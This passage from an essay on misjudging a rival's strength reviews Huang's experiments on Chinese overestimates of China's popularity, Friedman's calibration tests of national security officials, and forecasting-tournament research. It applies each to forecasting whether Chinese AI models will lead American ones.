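The multiple-choice format may have inflated these figures. If the true number was among the lowest options, a random guess would usually be too high. Huang therefore let people type any percentage from 0 to 100 in the main study, in spring 2021. The 2,545 participants still overestimated China's popularity by an average of 34.4 points per question, and 96.6% overestimated it on balance.

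Ignorance could still explain part of the error. The true share of people with positive views of China in 14 rich countries was 24%, so someone who had no idea and guessed 50% would have been 26 points too high even without any national pride. But on two questions, about Taiwan and about opinion leaders in Southeast Asia, the median guess was more than 50 points above the true figure, and so must have been above 50%. This suggests that people held a mistaken belief and weren't just picking a number in the middle.

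### What happened when people saw the real figures

Huang then showed the correct answers to about half of the participants, chosen at random. Each saw a reminder of their own guess and the real result twice, in red, with the name of the polling organisation. Everyone then answered questions about China's political system, its prospects and its success abroad.

On a scale from 0 to 100, people who had seen the real figures rated China's overall and domestic situation about 5 points lower than people who had not. Their expectations for its success abroad were 6.4 points lower. Most of their policy preferences didn't change, but they were less supportive of aggressive diplomacy.

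Huang invited the participants back two to four weeks later and asked them to guess the six poll results again. Those who had never seen the answers still overestimated the results by 34.5 points on average, compared with 12.9 points for those who had, so the correction had removed more than three fifths of the error. The effects on attitudes had barely faded, at 4.9 and 5.9 points.

Participants could have done this by memorising six numbers, so Huang added two questions the correction had not covered, about China's image in Latin America and global confidence in Chinese COVID-19 vaccines. People who had seen the earlier answers guessed lower on both, apparently because they had revised their general view of how the world saw China. The effect was smaller for vaccines, which Chinese media had praised heavily.

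In 2025 Huang ran a similar experiment on 559 Chinese students at Ohio State University. They also overestimated China's popularity on all six questions, but on the three questions used in both studies, they overestimated it by less than people in China had. Students who saw the real figures were less likely to agree that China was on the right track and scored lower on a measure of nationalism, which included questions about whether China was better than most other countries. The evidence that they became more doubtful about a coming "Chinese century" was weaker.

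### Propaganda or motivated reasoning?

Huang argues that propaganda and information control are a crucial cause of the overconfidence, because it was easier to correct than a psychological bias would be. Participants who relied on foreign media or had visited rich countries also overestimated less. People who guessed too high on all six questions changed their attitudes about as much as everyone else, although they might have resisted correction the most if pride were behind their guesses.

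These results count against a strong form of motivated reasoning, in which people reject whatever they don't want to hear. They are compatible with the milder form that Kunda described, in which people need a plausible case for the conclusion they want. People can easily build a case for China's popularity from years of flattering news stories, but it is much harder to maintain after a well-known pollster has supplied the exact number. Pride may therefore have helped create the mistaken belief, even though people gave it up when they were corrected.

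The experiments also tested only whether beliefs about China's standing affect nationalism, and Huang showed that correcting those beliefs can reduce it. Motivated reasoning would require nationalism to distort the beliefs, which is closer to what Herrmann studied among Americans. In Huang's earlier surveys, people with more inflated beliefs were also more nationalistic, but inflated beliefs could make people nationalistic, nationalists could be more willing to believe good news about China, or both.

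### Would the correction work for AI?

Huang measured reputation, but people may judge technology differently. Researchers found that the Chinese public still rated China well behind the United States in national power in the mid-2010s, but by 2020 most respondents in another study expected China to match American military power within ten years. Confidence can also be accurate. Michigan Public (2025) reported that 97% of Chinese people thought their country was in at least a somewhat strong position in the world, and most foreign analysts would agree.

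Poll results are also unusually easy to accept as a correction. The share of people in 14 countries who told Pew they liked China is known, even if those who disliked it had unfair reasons. The size of the capability gap, however, is disputed. Seeing Stanford's figure of 2.7% might make Chinese respondents more confident, while seeing CAISI's figure of eight months might make them less so. An experimenter who showed only one of these figures would change people's beliefs without necessarily making them more accurate.

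A Chinese reader might also reasonably distrust many of the best-known estimates of Chinese AI, because they come from American agencies, companies and research groups. Huang used established polling organisations partly to avoid giving people information from a rival government.

Researchers could test this more fairly by asking people in both countries to guess Chinese and American models' scores on several published benchmarks, showing half of them the actual scores, and asking everyone again a few weeks later about different benchmarks. This would measure factual errors on both sides. Correcting those errors might still not change what people want their governments to do, since most policy preferences in Huang's main study stayed the same.

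The benchmarks would need to be current. Foreign opinion of China has improved in many countries since Huang's main study, so Chinese people who made the same guesses today might be less wrong. AI scores go out of date much faster than measures of foreign opinion.

### Chinese experts who saw China behind

Chinese specialists in military AI were much less confident than the members of the public Huang surveyed. *The US Factor in Chinese Perceptions of Militarized AI* examined all 140 articles published between 1988 and 2022 in China's largest academic database with the words for "intelligent" and "military" in their titles. The writers included military officers, defence engineers, policy analysts and academics.

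The articles' authors admired American progress and worried about catching up. Ninety of the articles mentioned the United States, and they named it more often than all other countries combined. One described China's development of military AI as "relatively lagging behind". Some authors thought China also trailed Israel and Russia in putting AI to practical use. The study doesn't report how many articles rated China behind, so it supports only a general impression.

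Much of the anxiety came from American announcements. In 2014 the Pentagon announced its "Third Offset" strategy, which Chinese analysts understood as a plan to use AI to preserve American military superiority. In 2016 Google DeepMind's program AlphaGo beat a top human player at the board game Go, and the White House published two documents on AI policy. China released its own plan in 2017. It closely resembled the American documents and later alarmed Americans, so each country was partly reacting to the other's stated ambitions.

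Chinese experts had reasons besides the evidence to be pessimistic about China's position in AI. In 2017 Wang Li, who worked for China Electronics Technology Group Corporation, a state-owned maker of defence electronics, wrote that China "urgently needs to catch up" and should vigorously develop military uses of AI. Hu Xiaofeng of the Chinese military's National Defence University warned that a country that fell behind in intelligent weapons might never catch up, because a war might not leave it enough time. Both worked for organisations that, like the US Air Force in the late 1950s, stood to gain if the rival looked strong.

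The experts may still have been right, since American companies did lead in AI for most of the period and the experts were closer to the subject than any survey respondent. The sample favours enthusiasts, because people who write about military AI tend to think it matters. Two authors, Li Hao and Du Yanbo, warned that adopting AI on the basis of vague hopes could harm the military's modernisation, but the study found such caution rare.

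The articles were published openly, so they leave out classified assessments, and their authors may have avoided embarrassing the armed forces. The most recent ones are from 2022, before DeepSeek R1 and Kimi K3. Chinese officers who then thought their country was far behind may think differently now.

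## A calibration test of 2,000 national security officials

The Chinese officers and engineers who wrote about military AI were specialists, and they seem to have been less sure of their country's position than the public was. Jeffrey Friedman, a political scientist at Dartmouth College, tested whether professionals are generally good at knowing what they don't know. He questioned 1,894 military and civilian officials from more than 40 NATO allies and partner countries, and most of them would have scored better by answering 50% to every question (Friedman 2025, *The World Is More Uncertain Than You Think*).

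### How the surveys worked

Friedman ran 19 sessions between 2015 and 2023 at four military colleges: the US National War College, the NATO Defense College, the Canadian Forces College and Norway's Defence Intelligence School. Officers who reach the rank of colonel normally have to study at such a college. About a quarter of the participants were civilians from foreign ministries, intelligence agencies and other parts of government. In most sessions more than 90% of the class took part, so the results don't just describe officials who were keen to participate.

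Each official gave probabilities for 30 to 40 statements, which produced 63,130 judgments in all. Most statements concerned present facts, such as whether NATO's members spend more on defence than the rest of the world combined. Friedman could mark these immediately and give the officials individual feedback, which the colleges wanted in return for taking part. About 2,500 judgments were forecasts, such as the probability that Russia and Ukraine would declare a ceasefire by the end of 2022.

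The surveys measured officials' intuitions, and officials would take more care over a real decision. Friedman argues that intuition still matters because first impressions influence later analysis and officials often have to decide in a hurry.

### Worse than answering 50%

When officials said a statement had a 90% chance of being true, it was true 57% of the time. When they answered 0% or 100%, they were wrong more than a quarter of the time. Friedman compared them with 775 people recruited online and with volunteers in the Good Judgment Project, a large forecasting tournament. The table shows how often statements or events assigned a given probability turned out to be true.

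| Stated probability | Officials | People recruited online | Tournament volunteers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 80% | 55% | 55% | 75% |
| 95% | 62% | 55% | 85% |

The volunteers answered different questions, so the online group is the fairer comparison. Its members took the same survey as one of the War College classes and were about as overconfident as the officials, although judging world affairs was not their job.

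The officials' average Brier score was 0.280, where 0 is perfect and answering 50% to every question gives 0.250. About 68% of the officials scored worse than 0.250, and 16% scored worse than 0.335, the expected score from picking probabilities at random.

The officials did know something, since the statements they thought more likely were true more often, but they lost the benefit by overstating how much they knew. For the statements they rated at 90%, the average score was 0.57 × 0.1² + 0.43 × 0.9², or about 0.35. If they had said 57% instead, they would have scored about 0.245, slightly better than someone with no idea. Friedman calculates that 96% of the officials would have improved their scores by being less certain about every statement.

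In a 2021 class at the NATO Defense College, 63 students averaged 0.298. *Probability and Decision Making* (Friedman 2021), the feedback sent to that class, compared them with Harvard teaching fellows who had training in probability but no special knowledge of foreign policy. The fellows did better, averaging 0.234. They may have differed from the students in other ways, but their result suggests that knowledge of a subject does little to make up for poor calibration.

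Unfamiliarity with percentages doesn't explain the problem either. Friedman had some officials answer in the phrases American intelligence agencies use, and the statements they called "almost certain" were false 32% of the time.

### Asking the opposite question

The officials' errors were also larger for statements they thought were true. Statements they rated at 90% were true 57% of the time, a gap of 33 percentage points, while statements they rated at 10% were true 32% of the time, a gap of 22 points. They seemed more prone to believe false statements than to doubt true ones. But the choice of statements could produce the same pattern, because people who guess will look too ready to say yes if most of the statements on a survey are false.

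Friedman therefore wrote some questions in two opposite versions and randomly assigned each official one version. For example, some officials estimated the chance that the militant group Boko Haram had killed more civilians than ISIS since 2010, and others estimated the chance that ISIS had killed more than Boko Haram. Only one of these can be true, so the average answers to the two versions should add up to 100%, or slightly less to allow for a tie. Across 280 questions, the average total was 110%, and the total was above 100% for 244 questions.

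People may find it easier to imagine how something could be true than how it could be false, or they may tend to agree with any statement they are given. The second habit could matter outside surveys too, because officials spend much of their working lives judging statements that other people have written.

The wording of a question can therefore determine whether officials overestimate or underestimate a rival. An official who considers whether China has a secret model better than any American one will tend to rate the chance too high, and will also tend to do so when considering whether the United States is still comfortably ahead. Friedman suggests that this tendency to favour "yes" may contribute to threat inflation. That is plausible for intelligence agencies, whose questions are usually about threats, but the same tendency could make a ministry complacent if it asks only about its own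 strengths.

It also makes it easy for motivated reasoning to affect judgments. Someone who wants an alarming answer can get one from honest analysts by choosing what to ask them. Team B was similarly told to consider only whether the Soviet Union was more ambitious than the official estimates allowed.

### Using the check on AI

A government could run the same check on its own analysts. It would randomly split them into two groups and ask the first how likely it is that a Chinese model will score higher than every American model on the Epoch Capabilities Index at the end of 2027.

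The second half would estimate the chance that this will not happen, meaning that at least one American model will match or outscore the best Chinese one. The second version must include a tie so that the two versions cover every outcome.

Suppose the first group's average is 35% and the second group's is 75%. The total is 110%, so together the two groups lean towards "yes" by 10 points. If both groups lean equally, each average is 5 points too high, and the corrected chance of a Chinese lead is 30%. With small groups, a total of 110% could easily arise by chance, so the government would need many analysts or many pairs of questions.

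The check has a serious limitation, which is that it misses any bias that shifts answers to every version equally. For example, analysts at a second agency that wants a bigger budget might rate a Chinese lead 10 points more likely than they otherwise would, whichever version they receive.

| Analysts | "A Chinese model will lead" | "No Chinese model will lead" | Total | Corrected chance of a Chinese lead |
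|---|---|---|---|---|
| No stake | 35% | 75% | 110% | 30% |
| Want a bigger budget | 45% | 65% | 110% | 40% |

The budget motive raises one answer and lowers the other by the same amount, so the two still add up to 110%. Reversing the question removes the bias towards "yes" but not the bias from the budget motive.

A simpler precaution is to have every analyst divide 100% probability among several possibilities. Friedman's example is the aluminium tubes that Iraq was importing before the 2003 war. American analysts concluded that the tubes were for enriching uranium, but they were for conventional rockets. If analysts had estimated the chances of both uses together, they would have had to lower one to raise the other.

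### Two minutes of training

At the start of some surveys, Friedman showed a random group of officials a short briefing, which they spent an average of two minutes reading. It said that earlier classes had been overconfident, showed a graph of their results, and explained that almost everyone in those classes would have done better by being less certain. The 689 officials who saw the briefing scored 0.274, compared with 0.291 for the 643 who did not.

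This is a good improvement for a two-minute briefing, and random assignment makes it likely that the briefing caused it. But the briefed officials' score of 0.274 is still worse than the 0.250 they would have got by answering 50% every time. The briefing closed about two fifths of the gap between their original score and 0.250.

Friedman attributes 91% of the gain to added caution. The officials' answers averaged 28 points away from 50% without the briefing and 23 points away with it. An official who would have said 90% might now say 83%. If 57% of such statements are true, that change improves the score on them from about 0.35 to 0.31 without the official learning anything about the world.

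A briefed official would therefore be less sure whether China will lead in AI but probably no better at telling whether it will. The briefing would correct the bias caused by a motive only by chance. Suppose the evidence supports a 30% chance of a Chinese lead. A proud official who says 10% would move to about 17%, closer to 30%. A frightened official who says 45% would move to about 46%, slightly further away.

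Each official took only one survey, so the experiment can't show how long the effect lasts. *Assessing Overconfidence Among National Security Officials* (Olson, 2025) reports that the colleges have since built the training into their core courses and that Friedman has put the material online for other organisations.

### Why this is not evidence of a motive

Friedman's results can be explained without assuming that anyone wanted a particular answer. Few officials can have cared whether Boko Haram or ISIS had killed more people, yet they leaned towards "yes". Overconfidence appeared in all 19 sessions, among soldiers and civilians, among Americans and others, and in almost any subset of the questions. A desire for a particular answer, by contrast, should vary with the subject and with what a person stands to gain.

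Some of the questions concerned rivals. Besides the one about a ceasefire in Ukraine, Friedman mentions one on whether more than 30 countries had joined the Belt and Road Initiative, China's programme of investment abroad. But the article doesn't compare errors about China or Russia with errors about friendly countries, so it can't show whether officials overrated rivals in particular.

Friedman has published the data, so other researchers could look for this. They would have to sort the questions by country and check whether officials erred in the direction that made a rival look stronger. To keep the answers anonymous, the surveys recorded whether someone was an American citizen but no other nationality. Nearly all the Americans attended one college, so a difference between them and the others might come from the college. Friedman points out that countries such as China don't send officials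 to these colleges, so their officials may differ from those surveyed.

A new study could separate the causes better by asking equally difficult questions about rivals, allies and neutral countries, each in both versions, and by giving people with different stakes the same evidence. Plain overconfidence would make answers too extreme on all the questions, while the lean towards "yes" would shift answers according to the wording. A directional motive would push answers about the rival towards the same conclusion in both versions, most strongly among people who stood to gain. Assigning the stakes at random, for example by having some participants prepare a budget request, would rule out different starting beliefs as the explanation.

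### American forecasts of who wanted the bomb

The closest thing to such a comparison is Miller's (2021) *Learning to Predict Proliferation*, which examined almost 200 real American intelligence assessments, made between 1957 and 1966, of whether other countries intended to build nuclear weapons. Close to 80% were correct, but the early ones were poor. The calibration tables in Miller's *Online Appendix for “Learning to Predict Proliferation”* show that only 43% of the predictions made with complete certainty in 1957 and 1958 came true, compared with 94% from 1960 to 1966.

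The early mistakes were mostly false alarms, in which analysts wrongly expected a country to seek nuclear weapons. In the 1950s, they made this mistake at least twice each for West Germany, Japan, Italy, Canada, Belgium, the Netherlands and Sweden. All of these were American allies except Sweden, which was neutral. When Miller controlled for other differences between countries, analysts were no more likely to raise false alarms about adversaries than about allies. But the estimate for adversaries is imprecise, so a moderate bias against them could have gone unnoticed. Analysts were also less likely to miss an adversary's nuclear ambitions, which could reflect suspicion or just closer attention.

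These assessments came from the same series of National Intelligence Estimates, in the same years, as the missile gap forecasts. Fear of the Soviet Union doesn't easily explain why analysts thought Canada wanted the bomb. Some of the error about Soviet missiles may therefore have come from a general tendency to predict feared events, as well as from the Air Force's interest in its budget.

The nuclear forecasts also improved without the satellite photographs that ended the missile gap, because the satellites mostly photographed other countries' nuclear programmes. Miller attributes the improvement to the agencies learning from early failures. The forecasts improved most for countries the agencies had singled out as intelligence targets in 1958, which suggests that the agencies learned partly by collecting better information.

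### Analysts who were too cautious

Unlike Friedman's overconfident officials, Canadian intelligence analysts were underconfident. Mandel and Barnes (2014), in *Accuracy of forecasts in strategic intelligence*, scored 1,514 forecasts that 15 government analysts made about the Middle East and Africa between 2005 and 2011. The forecasts were on the right side of 50% in 94% of cases and had an average Brier score of 0.074. The analysts were most underconfident on difficult questions and on those that mattered most to policymakers. Mandel and Barnes (2017), in *Geopolitical Forecasting Skill in Strategic Intelligence*, again found good calibration and underconfidence in 2,013 forecasts.

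The analysts' results differ from those of Friedman's officials partly because the tasks differed. The analysts wrote about regions they knew and included forecasts they felt able to make, while the officials answered questions Friedman chose. People who are right 94% of the time also have little room to be overconfident. But easy questions can't be the whole explanation, because the analysts were more underconfident on the harder ones.

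Mandel and Barnes think accountability may have made the analysts careful. Managers reviewed each forecast, colleagues often commented on it, and the analysts had to defend it to sceptical readers. This fits Tetlock's finding that people make fewer errors when they know beforehand that they will have to justify their judgments. Friedman likewise suggests that organisations may correct, and even overcorrect, their members' natural overconfidence.

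Underconfidence needs the opposite remedy from the two-minute briefing. Mandel and Barnes made the Canadian forecasts more extreme with a formula:

t = f^a / (f^a + (1 − f)^a)

Here f is the original probability, t is the adjusted one, and a sets the strength of the adjustment. The best value of a was 2.2, which turns 75% into about 92% and 90% into about 99%. This reduced the typical gap between stated probabilities and actual frequencies from 12.7 to 4.2 percentage points. They chose that value using the same forecasts they tested it on, so it would probably work less well on new ones. They warn other agencies not to copy it without studying their own records.

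Forecasts in American intelligence reports have shown a less consistent pattern. Stastny and Lehner compared 99 of these forecasts with a prediction market in which intelligence staff traded on whether events would happen. The reports gave no numbers, so experienced analysts read them and estimated the probability each forecast implied, as Lehner and Stastny (2019) explain in *A response to Mandel’s (2019) commentary on Stastny and Lehner (2018)*. Friedman describes the forecasts as overconfident on some subjects, underconfident on others and poorly calibrated overall. Some of that error may have come from the analysts who read the reports, since they had to turn vague phrases into numbers and had opinions of their own.

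Friedman advises officials to treat outcomes that they or their advisers think likely as closer to 60% than to 90%. This advice is reasonable for a minister's first reaction to news of a Chinese model, but it would have made the Canadian forecasts much less accurate, because events given a 90% chance in those forecasts were nearly certain to happen. An agency needs a record of its own past forecasts to know which way to adjust the next one. Mandel and Irwin (2021) say in *Tracking accuracy of strategic intelligence forecasts* that most intelligence organisations don't track their accuracy.

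## Forecasting tournaments: scoring, training and teams

Few intelligence agencies track their own accuracy, but the Intelligence Advanced Research Projects Activity (IARPA), which funds research for American intelligence agencies, has funded a large study of other people's accuracy. The study was a forecasting tournament, held from 2011 to 2015, in which people gave probabilities for questions whose answers could later be checked, and the organisers scored the forecasts. Five university teams took part. According to *Mathematically aggregating experts’ predictions of possible futures*, thousands of people made over a million forecasts on hundreds of questions, most of which had an answer within a year.

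The psychologist Philip Tetlock's team, the Good Judgment Project, won. Tetlock, Mellers and colleagues report in *Forecasting Tournaments* (2014) that the team's best method was on the right side of 50% in 86.2% of its daily forecasts. It beat the other teams by 40% and the simple average of untrained people working alone by 60%.

### Questions, forecasters and scores

Intelligence agencies chose the questions, and many were about rival nations. One was whether Russia would test an intercontinental missile by a certain date. *Human and Algorithmic Predictions in Geopolitical Forecasting* mentions another question, about the risk of naval clashes in the South China Sea.

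The forecasters were volunteers from many countries. *Developing expert political judgment* (Chang, Chen and colleagues, 2016) reports that the project recruited them through professional societies, alumni associations, blogs and word of mouth. In the project's last two years, 83% were men, and two thirds had some postgraduate education. They could earn up to $250 in gift certificates for answering enough questions. They were not paid for accuracy, but they could see their score and rank.

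The project used Brier's original scale, from 0 to 2, where lower is better, and scored each forecast for every day it stood. Suppose a question is open for 100 days and the event happens. A forecaster says 40% for the first 60 days, which scores 0.72 a day, then 90% for the last 40 days, which scores 0.02 a day. The average is 0.44. Someone who said 90% from the start would score 0.02, so the method rewards people for being right early.

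Forecasters could also choose which questions to answer, and a person who picked easy ones would look skilled. The researchers therefore compared each score with the average score on the same question.

### What made the forecasts better

The project ran experiments inside the tournament. Mellers (2014) describes how the researchers randomly assigned forecasters to different conditions to test training, teamwork and the grouping of top performers. Tetlock and colleagues attribute the project's success to four things:

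| Method | Gain in accuracy | Compared with |
|---|---|---|
| Recruiting and keeping better forecasters | About 10% of the project's advantage | Other universities' forecasters |
| Training | About 10% | No training |
| Teams or prediction markets | About 10% | Working alone |
| Weighted and adjusted averaging | 35% | A simple average |

The project's largest gain came from giving more weight to people with better records and then moving the average away from 50%. The second step helps because each forecaster usually knows only part of what the group knows. Suppose two people start at 50% and each finds a different piece of three-to-one evidence. Each now says 75%, so their average is also 75%. But someone who had both pieces would have nine-to-one evidence and should say 90%. The formula that Mandel and Barnes applied to the Canadian forecasts turns 75% into exactly 90% when *a* is 2.

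The same adjustment does harm if the forecasters share a bias. Suppose the evidence supports 45%, but everyone in an agency wants a bigger budget and their forecasts average 60%. With *a* at 2, the formula turns 60% into 69%, but it would have turned an unbiased 45% into 40%. The gap between the biased and unbiased forecasts grows from 15 points to 29.

*Research summary*, a review of this literature, reports that people who worked in teams did best, followed by people who could only see each other's forecasts, and then people working alone. The gain from teamwork is surprising because groups were as biased as individuals in the experiments by Kertzer and colleagues. However, the tasks were very different. The tournament's teams answered questions with known deadlines and saw their scores, while Kertzer's groups reacted to invented scenarios and never found out whether they were right.

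There is little evidence that a team should include both hawks and doves. In an undergraduate thesis, *Exposure to Similar vs. Diverse Perspectives in Forecasting Tournaments*, Chen (2023) used data from a later tournament with 518 members of the public. Participants saw forecasts and reasons that supposedly came from teammates, and the researchers randomly varied whether these were similar or diverse. Diversity made no significant difference to accuracy. But reading five prepared comments is a weak substitute for arguing with colleagues, so a real mixed team might do better.

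Each year the project also moved its top 2% of forecasters into elite teams and called them superforecasters. They were just as good the next year, although some experts had expected their luck to run out, so their success was at least partly skill. It is less certain how much of it was talent, because the researchers did not choose them at random. Tetlock and colleagues acknowledge that ordinary forecasters might also have improved if someone had told them they were exceptional.

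### Less than an hour of training

Chang and colleagues tested the project's training over all four years. It began with the basics of probability, including how far to revise a forecast when new evidence arrives, and it warned about common biases. Later versions taught ten principles. Six concerned reasoning:

- find comparison classes, meaning similar past cases, and see how often the event happened
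- look for the right information
- adjust forecasts when there is reason to
- use mathematical and statistical models
- review forecasts afterwards
- choose questions that repay the effort

The other four were about politics, such as learning what powerful people want and allowing for accidents.

| Year | Untrained | Trained | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.42 | 0.38 | 10 to 11% |
| 2 | 0.39 | 0.34 | 12% |
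| 3 | 0.34 | 0.32 | 6% |
| 4 | 0.38 | 0.35 | 7% |

The paper's abstract gives the gain as 6 to 11%, slightly less than the paper's figure for the second year. Forecasters took the training once a year, and those who had it stayed ahead for all nine months of each tournament. That is a good result for an hour of training, although Friedman's two-minute briefing improved officials' scores, which were worse to begin with, by about 6%.

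The figures cover only people who answered more than 30 questions in a year. If weaker forecasters found the training boring and gave up, some of the apparent gain would come from their absence. The effect appeared in all four years, so chance is unlikely to explain it, but the same kind of dropout could have happened every year.

In the first year, some forecasters took a course on building scenarios and challenging assumptions, similar to the training intelligence agencies already used. It worked as well as the course on probability. This is reassuring for the agencies, but it makes it harder to tell which part of the training helps.

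Of the principles taught in training, the use of comparison classes is the most promising. In the tournament's fourth year, trained forecasters ticked boxes to show which principles they had used, and forecasts based on comparison classes were the most accurate. For a question about whether a Chinese model will lead an index by December, a forecaster might begin by counting how often Chinese models have led it before. This draws attention away from the latest release and leaves less room to choose evidence selectively.

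When forecasters said they had used the "other perspectives" principle, their forecasts were less accurate than those of the untrained group. That fits the poor record of perspective-taking between rivals, but it is weak evidence because the forecasters chose when to use each principle. They may have turned to other people's views when they had little other information.

### Skill without a stake

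These results don't show that training removes a motive to reach a particular conclusion. Tetlock and colleagues report that the volunteers showed about as little overconfidence as weather forecasters, but the volunteers had no budget to defend, and the tournament gave them a reason to be accurate. The same training might only make an official with a stake in the answer better at defending the one they prefer.

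One later analysis tried to determine how much the project's methods had reduced each of three kinds of error: random noise, systematic bias and lack of information. According to *Research summary*, about half of the improvement from training, teams and selection came from less noise, and about a quarter each from less bias and better information. The reviewer could not follow all of the mathematics and put little weight on the result.

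Even if that analysis is right, "bias" in it is broader than motivated reasoning, since it includes any consistent tendency, such as expecting too much change. It can also fail to reflect motivated reasoning, because a forecaster who overrates China by 10 points and underrates France by 10 points has an average bias of zero.

An earlier study by Tetlock comes closer to measuring resistance to unwelcome evidence. Tetlock collected about 29,000 predictions from 284 experts and divided the experts into "foxes", who draw on many ideas, and "hedgehogs", who explain most things with one. When events surprised them, he compared how far they changed their minds with how far their own earlier odds implied they should. Collins, in *Expert Political Judgment*, reports that foxes moved 59% of the required amount and hedgehogs 19%. If an expert's odds implied a fall from 80% to 40%, a typical fox would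 have gone down to 56% and a typical hedgehog only to 72%.

The hedgehogs may have been protecting a favourite theory, which would be a directional motive. They may also have decided that the event wasn't a fair test of it. Tetlock and colleagues list two common excuses for a failed prediction, that the event almost happened or that it will still happen later. These excuses are sometimes true and are easy to make about AI. A person who predicted a Chinese lead by 2025 can point to DeepSeek R1 and say that China nearly took the lead, or that it will by 2028.

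The Brier score also does little to discourage small exaggerations. If a forecaster believes that the chance is *p* but reports *q*, the average penalty on the scale from 0 to 1 is (q − p)². An official who believes 30% but reports 45% therefore loses only 0.0225 points per question, a small penalty if the exaggeration helps secure a larger budget. The exaggeration becomes visible only over many questions. After 100 such forecasts, the official's average forecast would be about 15 percentage points higher than the share of events that happened.

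There is little evidence on whether forecasters' nationality or politics distorts their answers about rivals. Chang and colleagues tested whether intelligence, open-mindedness and persistence predicted accuracy, but did not test nationality or party. *Predicting progress* found that political ideology was of limited use in predicting accuracy in a three-year tournament with 520 people. But the tournament's questions were about global trends such as armed conflict and carbon dioxide, which seldom make one country look better at another's expense.

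The Good Judgment Project's records could provide a better test. Its forecasters came from many countries and answered questions about Russian missiles and Chinese ships. A researcher could check whether American forecasters overestimated the chance of hostile acts by Russia or China more than forecasters from other countries did, and whether the Americans made the same error about allies.

### Forecasting and political moderation

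Forecasting may also affect what people want. Barbara Mellers, Philip Tetlock and Hal Arkes (2019) randomly assigned people to a forecasting tournament or to a group that made no forecasts. A sample question was whether President Trump would announce withdrawal from the Trans-Pacific Partnership, a trade agreement, within 100 days of taking office (Harford 2018, *Why good forecasters become better people*). Afterwards, the forecasters held more moderate views on a range of policies than the other group did, and thought their political opponents were less extreme.

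Random assignment makes this better evidence than a comparison between people who like forecasting and people who don't. But neither Harford nor Good Judgment, a company that grew out of the project and sells forecasts, gives the size of the change. A small shift on an attitude scale might not alter anyone's vote. The attitudes were also self-reported, and people who had spent months giving careful probabilities may have felt they ought to sound reasonable.

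The study's abstract, reprinted in Marginal Revolution's *Forecasting tournaments, epistemic humility and attitude depolarization* (2018), suggests a mechanism. People tend to talk about politics in absolute terms, and a tournament makes them restate their slogans as probabilities and then see how accurate those were. A separate study, *Intellectual Humility and Probabilistic Belief*, offers some support, finding that people were humbler about political and moral beliefs they held as probabilities than about those they held as simply true or false. This is only an association, and humility about a belief could equally lead people to think of it as a probability.

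Harford notes that centrism isn't always a virtue, and a more moderate view isn't always more accurate. In 1960, someone whose estimate fell between those of the US Air Force and the Army would have expected about 125 Soviet missiles on launchers in mid-1961, when there were four. Also, the experiment was about American domestic politics, and no one has tested whether a year of forecasting would soften an American's view of China or a Chinese person's view of the United States.

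### A hawk and a sceptic

A tournament can still help two people who disagree about China, even if neither of them changes. Suppose they both answer this question:

*On 31 December 2027, will the best Chinese model score at least as high as the best American model on the Epoch Capabilities Index?*

A hawk says 70% and a sceptic says 20%. On the scale from 0 to 1, they would score as follows:

| | Forecast | If it happens | If it doesn't |
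|---|---|---|---|
| Hawk | 70% | 0.09 | 0.49 |
| Sceptic | 20% | 0.64 | 0.04 |
| Mean of their two scores | | 0.365 | 0.265 |
| Their averaged forecast | 45% | 0.30 | 0.20 |

Whatever happens, the averaged forecast scores 0.0625 better than the mean of the two forecasters' scores. With two forecasters, the difference is always the square of half the distance between their forecasts, here 0.25². A government that doesn't know which of them to trust therefore does better, on average, by using 45% than by picking one of them at random. If it knew whose forecast would be closer to the outcome, it would do better still by using that forecast alone.

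One question isn't enough to show which forecaster is more accurate. Suppose the true chance is 30%, so the sceptic is off by 10 points and the hawk by 40. The hawk still gets the better score if the event happens, which it will 30% of the time. If they gave the same answers to ten separate questions of this kind, the hawk would come out ahead about 15% of the time. With 50 questions, that falls to about 1%.

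*Evaluating LLMs on Real-World Forecasting Against Expert Forecasters* (2025) cites a calculation in which a perfect forecaster competes with one whose probabilities contain a good deal of random error. Over 50 questions, the worse forecaster wins 24% of the time. Most forecasters are harder to tell apart than these two.

These calculations also assume that the questions are independent, and questions about AI often aren't. If a Chinese company released an exceptional model in November, that model might lead ten indexes in December. The hawk would then appear to have made ten separate correct forecasts, when all ten depended on the same release.

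### Tournaments on AI and China

The Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), a research centre at Georgetown University, set up a forecasting website called Foretell for questions about technology and security, many of which concerned the United States and China. CSET's *Future Indices* describes how CSET staff wrote three scenarios that differed partly in how tense relations between the two countries became, and used the crowd's forecasts to see which scenario the world was moving towards. Foretell became part of a programme called INFER in January 2022, according to CSET's *Forecasting U.S.-China Decoupling in the Semiconductor Industry*. RAND now runs INFER's successor.

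The early results were encouraging. RAND Forecasting Initiative's *CSET Foretell Blog* lists a March 2021 post reporting that the crowd had beaten projections from historical data. That is the right comparison, because a crowd isn't worth consulting if it can't beat extrapolation from past figures. But the crowd's average forecast for American trade with China in 2020 was $506 billion, and the actual figure was $560.1 billion. The crowd may have overestimated the break between the two economies or the effect of the pandemic.

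Forecasters have a mixed record on AI itself. In 2022 the Forecasting Research Institute, a non-profit organisation, asked superforecasters and specialists how AI models would score on benchmarks in mathematics, general knowledge and reading. The models did much better than most of them expected. Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* gives the probabilities they had assigned to the results that occurred:

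| Benchmark | Specialists | Superforecasters |
|---|---|---|
| MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% |
| MMLU (general knowledge) | 25% | 7.2% |
| QuALITY (reading) | 43.5% | 20.1% |

The specialists' scores average about 0.50 and the superforecasters' about 0.77 when these forecasts are scored as yes-or-no questions. Three related benchmarks are too few to show that superforecasters are always too cautious about AI. But these superforecasters thought each of the results unlikely, even though they had proved their skill in geopolitics and had no obvious stake in the answer.

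A tournament has to ask about both countries to distinguish bias about a rival from a general error about AI progress. An American who underrates next year's Chinese models may be influenced by national pride, or may underrate next year's models from every country. If a forecaster's predicted scores are 10 points too low for both Chinese and American models, the error is about the technology, and the forecast of the gap between the countries may still be accurate.

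Forecasts for 2025 were better. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* compares a survey's predictions with results on five benchmarks related to AI research and finds that the median forecast was mostly accurate. Many respondents were junior AI professionals who expected human-level AI by 2040 and feared the consequences. A critic could have dismissed them as alarmists, much as officials once dismissed the Army's missile estimates as self-interested. Their task was easier than that of the 2022 forecasters, though, because they were looking only a year ahead.

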